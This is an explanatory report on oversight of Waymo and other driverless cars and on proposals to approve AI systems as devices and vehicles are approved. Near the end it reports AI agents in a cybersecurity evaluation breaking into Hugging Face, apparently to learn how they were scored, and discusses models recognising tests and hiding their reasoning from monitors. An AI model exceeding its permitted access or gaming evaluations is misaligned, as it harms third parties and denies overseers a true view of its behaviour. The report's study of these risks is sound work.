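### Needless braking on the road

In October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to drivers who were testing its driver-assistance features. Within hours, some reported that their cars were braking for no reason. The update could interrupt communication between two chips, causing the software to misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Tesla withdrew the update, corrected it within about a day and recalled 11,704 cars. It knew of no crashes.

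Honda's case has moved much more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after 278 complaints about unexpected braking in Accords and CR-Vs, and widened it in April 2024 to about three million vehicles. Honda suggested that some owners had not understood the system's limitations. That may be true of some complaints, but a driver following a Honda that brakes unexpectedly can't be expected to know those limitations.

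Tesla could identify its fault quickly because the needless braking began right after an update. A fault is harder to find when a system has always braked needlessly once in many thousands of miles, because investigators have to separate those cases from the many in which the car rightly braked for something the driver had missed.

### How NHTSA oversees driverless cars

An automated driving system performs the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. It has to brake and also decide when to yield, whom to obey and where it may go. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet of robotaxis.

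NHTSA does not approve these systems. Makers certify that their vehicles meet standards for brakes, lights and crash protection, but those standards don't cover how well the system drives. For nearly a decade NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments. It does not approve or comment on them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

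The agency relies instead on information about what happens on the road. A standing order issued in 2021 requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the 30 seconds beforehand. They have five days to report the most serious ones.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA still opened an investigation. Even if the car braked sooner than a human would have, it may have been going too fast past a school with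 children and a crossing guard nearby.

The reporting system depends on companies being honest. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

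The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so NHTSA can't calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. The FDA couldn't calculate a failure rate for AEDs for the same kind of reason.

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update them all within days and check that the new software has loaded, although it is harder to tell whether the software works. General Motors had to rely on dealers to install its 2016 airbag fix, and later found that some cars might not have received it.

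NHTSA is now trying to write standards for how automated vehicles drive. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans to define "behavioral competencies" for these vehicles and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to ask for public comment first and finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants the tests to be objective enough that a manufacturer can be certain whether its vehicle passes.

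The legal requirement for objective tests makes that difficult. A laboratory can repeat a test with a stopped school bus on an empty track, but a car may pass that test and still fail on a busy street, where it also has to predict what other vehicles will do. NHTSA could vary the scenes, but each variation would have to give the same result in every laboratory.

Meanwhile the agency is removing requirements written for human drivers. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human can drive. Hawkins (2026), in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*, noted that this would help Tesla, whose planned Cybercab has neither pedals nor a steering wheel. These vehicles would still have to stop as well as those with a pedal.

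### Permits and approvals elsewhere

California requires companies to get a permit before testing or deploying driverless cars on its roads. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one. It must cover at least 50,000 miles in each phase before applying to deploy ordinary cars commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles per phase.

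The company must also submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates its substance and may hire outside experts to help. As Covington points out, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. California's officials therefore have a freedom closer to the FDA's than to NHTSA's in judging imperfect evidence.

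A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, speed, location or use in bad weather without suspending the whole permit, but it has no power outside the state.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company takes legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to have a separate permit scheme for pilot services before then.

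The European Union has had a type-approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. An authority examines the maker's safety concept, audits how the company manages safety, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and public roads. The maker must then report how the vehicle performs in use. At first the EU limited these approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of each type a year.

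The EU, Britain and many other countries also apply vehicle regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations. One of these, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. It makes a rare attempt to define good driving in numbers. Its model human driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The automated system should avoid any such crash that this driver would avoid.

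UN negotiators have since drafted a general regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case and an audit of the maker. They wrote one version for countries with type approval and another for those, like the United States, that use self-certification.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars broke this law.

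The cars' software had a second rule against blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could now determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the road, while children might still be crossing. The rule had not caused this behaviour before the change.

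| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Mid-September 2025** | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| **22 September** | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, the first known case |
| **17 October** | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| **30 October** | Waymo decides on an urgent correction, having found the cause that month |
| **5–17 November** | Waymo updates every affected car |
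| **2 December** | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| **10 December** | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo declined to restrict its service near schools, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

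The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on because of the worker's wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

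On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

The update may still have had some effect. Waymo had used the faulty software widely for about nine weeks before finishing the update, and the query came almost a year later, after perhaps 35 more weeks of school. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about four-fifths would have come after the update. NHTSA has not given the exact share. If it was only just over half, the weekly rate fell considerably, and the rate per mile fell even further if Waymo was also driving more. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which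 may reflect later improvements.

But a recall is supposed to correct the defect, and Waymo had declared this one corrected before it filed the paperwork. The dangerous behaviour turned out to have at least two causes, and Waymo had found one of them.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The first three counts in this table come from NHTSA's records. For the November recalls, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) uses the count from the new filings, while some other reports repeated the June figure.

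| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2025** | 3,067 | Pass a stopped school bus | Software update |
| **May 2026** | 3,791 | Drive onto a flooded road | At first, tighter weather limits and new maps |
| **June 2026** | 3,871 | Enter freeway construction zones at speed | Software update and operational changes |
| **November 2026** | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
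| **November 2026** | 4,488 | Fail to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

Waymo's interim remedy for flooding was to limit where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo had applied these limits to every affected car by 20 April, while it was still working on a permanent fix. A defibrillator maker can't do the same, because it can't control where or when a patient has a cardiac arrest.

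Freeway construction zones proved harder. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The company halted freeway driving again, updated its software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

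Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it.

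On 11 November the California DMV amended Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and noted that incidents had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo described the incidents as largely isolated and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Highway 101, but suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

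Waymo filed the two November recalls eight days after the ban. The hand-signal recall came after a collision. A car had been following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing.

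California acted within days because it could change a permit, whereas NHTSA would normally have had to investigate and establish a defect before ordering anything. Waymo's voluntary suspension temporarily gave the rest of the country the same protection. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, which raises the question of how much evidence is enough.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

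Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing on each mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a car with a failure rate higher than 3/*n* would drive *n* miles without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/*n* the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate.

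American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show that driverless cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. With one death, it would need about 474 million. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, did a similar calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles.

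Smaller improvements take far longer to prove. If driverless cars had 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles and human drivers had one, the driverless cars would have to travel roughly five billion miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance.

California's minimum of 100,000 test miles can't show much about rare dangers. A car that drove them without a failure could still fail once every 33,000 miles, or about every two and a half years for a typical American driver. The mileage rule can catch a system that is plainly not ready, but the safety case has to provide the rest of the evidence.

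The DMV will face the same problem when it reviews Waymo's freeway fix. Suppose Waymo's cars encounter 1,000 lane closures in tests and enter none. The true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. If the fleet encountered 1,000 closures a week, up to three cars a week might drive in among the road workers.

A fleet of 4,488 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 300 million miles in about 15 months, much faster than Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and Waymo changes its software repeatedly. The August 2025 release introduced a danger that millions of earlier miles could not have revealed. Those miles are still useful evidence about the parts of the system that did not change, but nobody has a precise way to decide how much weight to give them.

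### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers'

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The comparison of Waymo with human drivers took Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It excluded freeways. It adjusted the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where Waymo drove most, because busy streets have more crashes per mile. It also raised that rate to allow for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about a third of all injury crashes.

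Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury than the human benchmark. They had two crashes with a suspected serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 13. That is an 85% reduction, but with so few crashes the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Potter reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

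Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. They found nine claims for property damage, compared with about 78. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they exclude many crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo.

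Waymo employees took part in both studies, and the company chooses where and when its cars drive. Most of the miles come from warm cities with little snow. The benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so a system could beat the average and still fall short of Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. The adjustment for unreported crashes also favours Waymo, but without it a reduction of 80% would still be about 70%.

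These objections are too small to explain a difference of that size. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The evidence is weaker for freeways, which the main comparison left out, and it does not cover other companies' systems.

The effect of driverless cars on deaths remains uncertain. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. If deaths occurred at a rate of one per 100 million miles, there would be a 28% chance of none in that distance. Researchers would also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

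Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that even a good average is not enough, because a company should not be able to offset a dangerous behaviour with safe miles elsewhere. The recalls support his argument. None of the cars that passed school buses hit anyone, so those incidents add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Human drivers who pass a stopped school bus get a ticket even if no child was in the road.

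## Proposals to certify AI as devices and cars are certified

An AI system that doses insulin or drives a car is regulated as a medical device or as part of a vehicle. Software that screens job applicants, or a general-purpose model that writes and runs code, usually needs no approval before release. Several authors have proposed premarket approval for such systems, mostly following the example of the FDA.

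### An FDA for algorithms

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a U.S. Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, made an early and detailed proposal for a federal agency that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market. Engineers train machine-learning systems instead of programming every step, so they struggle to predict or explain the systems' errors. When IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a quiz question about U.S. cities, its engineers could only guess why. Blame for harm is also hard to assign when one company writes the code, another supplies the data and a third adapts the result. Some of these systems can do grave damage, for example by mismanaging a power grid. Tutt concludes that lawsuits and criminal law would respond too slowly.

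The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and leave most alone. It could set performance standards for the rest. Tutt suggests that a driverless car should be shown, with 95% confidence, to have fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and 80 injuries per 100 million miles. Tutt also suggests that a hiring algorithm should not underrepresent any legally protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours.

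Under the driving standard, the number of miles a company needs depends heavily on which harm a regulator counts. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident to meet the limit on deaths, but fewer than four million without an injury to meet the limit on injuries. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, too few to meet the limit on deaths even without a fatal accident. A regulator could more sensibly approve cars on their injury record and keep watching for deaths.

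Tutt cites the history of drug regulation in reply to those who think such an agency is premature. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine containing diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a later proposal for approving AI, recounts that the company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress required evidence of safety before sale. It added stricter rules on clinical trials in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects around the world. Tutt wants Congress to act on algorithms before a comparable disaster.

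This history is a good argument for making companies run tests they would otherwise skip. It is less helpful for deciding what to do when nobody knows which test to run. A simple toxicity test would have exposed the 1937 poison, but no equally simple test can show that a general-purpose model is safe.

Tutt also wants a single agency for all dangerous algorithms, because the same algorithm might drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two regulators could treat it differently. Sometimes they should, because the right threshold for acting depends on the harm each error does, and that differs between a car and an aircraft even if the software is identical. A central agency could share its expertise in machine learning, but it would still need people who understand the effects of particular failures, such as an airbag firing late.

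### Approving the model or its use

Two research institutes that studied the FDA came to different conclusions about what a regulator should approve. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It argues that foundation models are at least as complex as the FDA's Class III devices and more novel, and that their risks may be as severe. A fault in one model can also reach every product built on it. The institute therefore recommends that regulators approve foundation models before release, with a second approval for high-risk uses. Developers would have to show that their models merit approval, and outside auditors would check their evidence.

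The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, and calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It finds that the FDA's methods best fit individual applications, where a regulator can test whether a product does a particular job safely. For foundation models, whose possible harms nobody can fully list in advance, the institute thinks financial regulators' handling of systemic risk may be a better guide. It would at least require developers to document their models and training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

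Whether regulators should test the model or the finished product depends on the harm. For wrong diagnoses, the AI Now Institute is right, because only a test of the finished product can measure how often they happen. But if a model can break into computer networks for anyone who asks, there may be no later product to examine. Regulators could then test the model for that one ability, which is a much narrower task than certifying it as safe.

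The AI Now Institute also values the FDA for the knowledge it produces. Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they needed evidence to sell them. The institute complains that AI policy has focused on harm and neglected whether the products work. A regulator can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. The ICD fits this account imperfectly. Requiring approval before sale guarantees only the evidence that the regulator demands, and the trials that established the ICD's benefit came more than a decade after its approval.

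Drugs have a further safeguard that many AI systems lack. Doctors can decline to prescribe a disappointing drug, and insurers can refuse to pay for it. Employers and government offices choose the software they use on job applicants or benefit claimants, who may not know it exists.

### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* takes the certification of aircraft as its main model and would start much earlier than the FDA does. It would cover any model whose training requires more computation than a set threshold:

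1. The developer applies for permission to train the model, describing its expected abilities, the timetable, and the safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists specific requirements for release, and the developer proposes an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may deploy it and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

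Starting oversight before release makes sense because a model can be stolen, or its developer can use it internally, before any customer sees it. It can also do harm during testing, and a regulator who first examined it just before release could not help prevent that. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation that the evaluator METR published in August.

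*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving toward government approval in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. As risks grew, they would have to submit a safety case, and eventually they might need permission, as is required for rocket launches and certain biological experiments.

The practical case for these schemes is that few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few to examine. Choosing which models to examine is harder. The AI Now Institute objected that an American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, just above the largest model then in use, and ignored where people would use the models. The threshold has since become a worse guide. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities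 for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used less computation than this, including some that advanced the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, also cites training computation as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and recommends that any threshold in law be easy to change.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful about the whole approach. Their *An FDA for AI?* (2024) defines approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments, and finds several ways in which the most advanced AI fits it badly. The product is hard to define, and many companies and people are involved in developing and using it. Regulators are deeply uncertain about the possible harms, and some of those harms could spread beyond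 the original user, whereas a harmful drug usually harms only the patient who takes it.

A regulator can partly solve the problem of definition by approving one version for stated conditions, as the FDA did with IDx-DR. The uncertainty about harms is harder to resolve. *Certified Safe* itself lists among the main challenges writing requirements that cover everything a model must satisfy and designing reliable experiments to test each one. Carpenter and Ezell think that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help.

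### The case against approval

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson oppose licensing AI in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They call such proposals "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" and fear that the United States would lose its lead in computing. They point to the success of America's digital economy, most of which grew over the past quarter-century without anyone having to approve new software.

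The history of the ICD lends some support to this objection. An approval agency can make the same two kinds of error as the machines it regulates. It can approve a harmful product or hold back a useful one. The FDA took two years to decide on the ICD. If the seven-percentage-point difference in one-year survival in the AVID trial applied to everyone eligible, about 70 more people would have died for every 1,000 who went a year without the device. Nobody could have identified those 70 people, whereas a patient killed by a faulty device can be identified, and the death may lead to a lawsuit.

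Approval can also protect large companies from small ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that the cost of compliance could reduce the number of developers, and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. The regulator may also come to depend on the industry. Company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, by one 2022 estimate, and the agency negotiates with the companies over how it will use the money. The AI Now Institute considers this a serious weakness.

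Supporters of approval can answer much of this objection by limiting which systems need it. Tutt would exempt the vast majority of algorithms. Approval can also be quick, as when the FDA took six days to widen the ICD's approved use. The objection is strong against licensing all software, but much weaker against licensing only systems that can kill people by mistake.

Approval could also limit lawsuits. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic*, premarket approval shields medical device makers from many claims. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection in exchange for a superficial review, injured people could be worse off than if no approval were required.

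American courts might limit an AI agency in other ways. In 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws, so the AI Now Institute advises Congress to spell out any new agency's powers. The institute also expects companies to argue that some rules on AI violate their freedom of speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that requiring approval would still be constitutional. Neither view rules out a licensing law, but an agency would be unwise to rely on vague older statutes to require licenses.

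### Five conditions for a useful test

A regulator can learn a lot from testing an AED because the device reads one kind of signal and makes one main decision. Experts usually agree on the right answer, the software stays the same until the maker changes it, and investigators can check the device's decisions afterwards. The table compares three AI systems on these conditions. One is a sepsis alarm, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

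| Condition | Sepsis alarm | Benefits decision | General-purpose model working as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range of inputs** | Mostly holds | Partly holds | Does not hold |
| **One defined action** | Holds | Mostly holds | Does not hold |
| **Agreed right answer** | Partly holds | Partly holds | Holds for some tasks |
| **Software that stays fixed** | Can hold | Holds between changes in the rules | Holds for the model at best |
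| **Failures that can be counted** | Partly holds | Partly holds | Rarely holds |

#### Inputs

A sepsis alarm reads a set list of measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests. Its maker can test it on past records from several hospitals, much as AED makers test their devices on recorded heart rhythms. The main danger is that the alarm will be used at a hospital that takes blood tests less often or treats sicker patients than those hospitals did. A benefits system may read a form with fixed fields, but disability claims also include medical reports in free text.

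An agent may read anything a user, a website or another program sends it, and some of this may come from people trying to mislead it. A test library can include examples of such tricks, but attackers can read about the library and invent others.

#### Actions

The alarm either sounds or stays silent. A benefits system has a few more possible outputs, such as granting a claim, refusing it or passing it to an official. A tester can examine each output.

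An agent takes a series of actions, and an action that is harmless alone can cause harm in combination with others. With only ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, so they have to guess which ones are dangerous. A company can make testing easier by restricting what the agent may do. An agent that can only draft refunds for a clerk to approve is much easier to test than one with access to the company's bank account.

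#### Right answers

Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has sepsis and when it began. A sepsis alarm also changes the outcome it is supposed to predict. If doctors give antibiotics after a warning and the patient stays well, they may never know whether the warning was right. Testing the alarm on past records avoids this problem, but doesn't show whether the warnings help patients.

The law is supposed to determine the answer in a benefits case, and a simple income limit does, but whether someone is too disabled to work is less clear-cut. The Social Security Administration uses AI tools in disability cases, and Engstrom and Ho (2019) argue in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* that conventional legal review has shortcomings both before and after an agency adopts such tools. Past decisions are an appealing but flawed standard for testing, because a system that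 matches them perfectly will reproduce the officials' mistakes.

An agent that proves theorems can have a clearer standard than either of these, because a computer can check the proof. But when an agent negotiates a contract or advises someone about a divorce, there may be several good answers, and two competent graders may disagree about whether an answer is bad.

#### Fixed software

A hospital can keep using the same version of an alarm for years, and the FDA's change plans offer a way to control updates. Benefits software has to change whenever the rules change, but officials know when that happens and can repeat the tests.

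*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of AI devices as the most accountable of the regimes it compares, partly because most of these devices use fixed algorithms whose logic reviewers can examine. This overstates what reviewers can do with neural networks, whose logic they can seldom read directly. They can, however, repeat a test on a fixed version and expect the result to remain valid. The paper leaves open whether the same oversight will work for generative devices.

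A developer can also freeze an agent's underlying model, but the agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and what it has stored from earlier tasks. Two customers who start with the same model can end up with agents that behave quite differently, and neither could predict their own agent's behaviour from the model's approval alone.

#### Counting failures

Hospital staff can count false alarms and look for cases of sepsis that the software missed. A benefits office gets less accurate information about its software's mistakes. If the software wrongly refuses 500 people and a fifth of them appeal successfully, the office learns of only 100 mistakes. It will hear about even fewer wrongly approved claims, because people seldom appeal against a payment. Officials can correct for this by re-examining a random sample of all decisions.

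Companies can record everything an agent does, which gives investigators far better data than doctors had on the early ICDs. But somebody still has to recognise a failure in those records, and the harm may appear in another organisation's computers. If thousands of copies share a fault, one unusual event can also trigger it in all of them at once, so past successes are weaker evidence about the risk than the 3/*n* rule implies.

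Most of these problems shrink if a company gives a general-purpose model one narrow job. A model that only checks whether benefit applications are complete could pass a test much like an AED's. This supports the AI Now Institute's preference for regulating applications, although it doesn't help when people use the same model for something else.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. A capable AI model can notice the signs of a test without anyone programming it to do so.

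Events in 2026 make this concern more than theoretical. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to do so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that recent models can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to, and that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down. Neither finding shows how often models behave well only during tests, but both weaken the assumption that testers see a model's ordinary behaviour.

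More realistic tests would help, as would comparing test results with records of real use. Crash laboratories don't need these precautions because a car can't prepare for the test.

### What AI law requires now

No general AI law in the United States or the European Union yet requires anything as demanding as the FDA's premarket approval. Most current and planned requirements are closer to self-certification or surveillance.

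| Requirement | Status in December 2026 | Closest older system |
|---|---|---|
| **EU: the provider assesses its own high-risk system** | Applies from December 2027 | Self-certification |
| **EU: an outside body assesses certain products** | Applies to AI in these products from August 2028 | Approval |
| **California: published safety frameworks and incident reports** | In force | Surveillance, with some self-certification |
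| **New York: published safety frameworks and incident reports** | Applies from January 2027 | Surveillance, with some self-certification |
| **Illinois: annual independent audits** | Audits start in 2028 | Factory inspection, but by private auditors |
| **US government access to models before release** | Voluntary | Approval, in effect, if the government can block a release |

#### The European Union

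The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, examples include software that sorts job applications and some systems that control access to essential public services. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements.

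For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems, the provider does this alone. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify its own quality management, examine its own technical documents and check its own design process. A provider could therefore certify its own system for deciding benefits before putting it on the market, much as carmakers in the United States certify their own cars.

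The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the exceptions. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside assessment by a "notified body" unless they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which often includes assessment by a notified body. A sepsis alarm could therefore face a stricter check than a system that decides whether a family receives housing support. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses on the list.

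A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn in use, however, a change that the provider planned and documented at the start does not require one. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that for most listed uses no regulator has to authorise the plan.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore keep using an unassessed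 system for more than three years.

The main reason for the delay is that the EU's official standards are late. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the law, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated that month. The EU therefore lacks agreed ways to meet its rules, much as NHTSA lacked an adequate crash-test dummy in 1972.

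The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and delayed the requirements. The delay is easier to defend. Self-certification works tolerably for cars because NHTSA can buy a car and repeat an objective test. But a regulator will struggle to disprove a provider's declaration that its software meets a broad requirement if nobody has agreed how to measure it.

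#### The American states

California and New York apply their laws to the companies that develop the most advanced models, whatever people use those models for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

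The incident reports resemble those that NHTSA requires after robotaxi crashes. Like those reports, they can't show how often incidents happen unless the regulator also knows how much people use the models. The published frameworks are mandatory, unlike the safety assessments that NHTSA encourages for driverless cars. But they largely describe precautions that the AI companies chose themselves, whereas a carmaker certifies that its vehicle meets a standard the government wrote.

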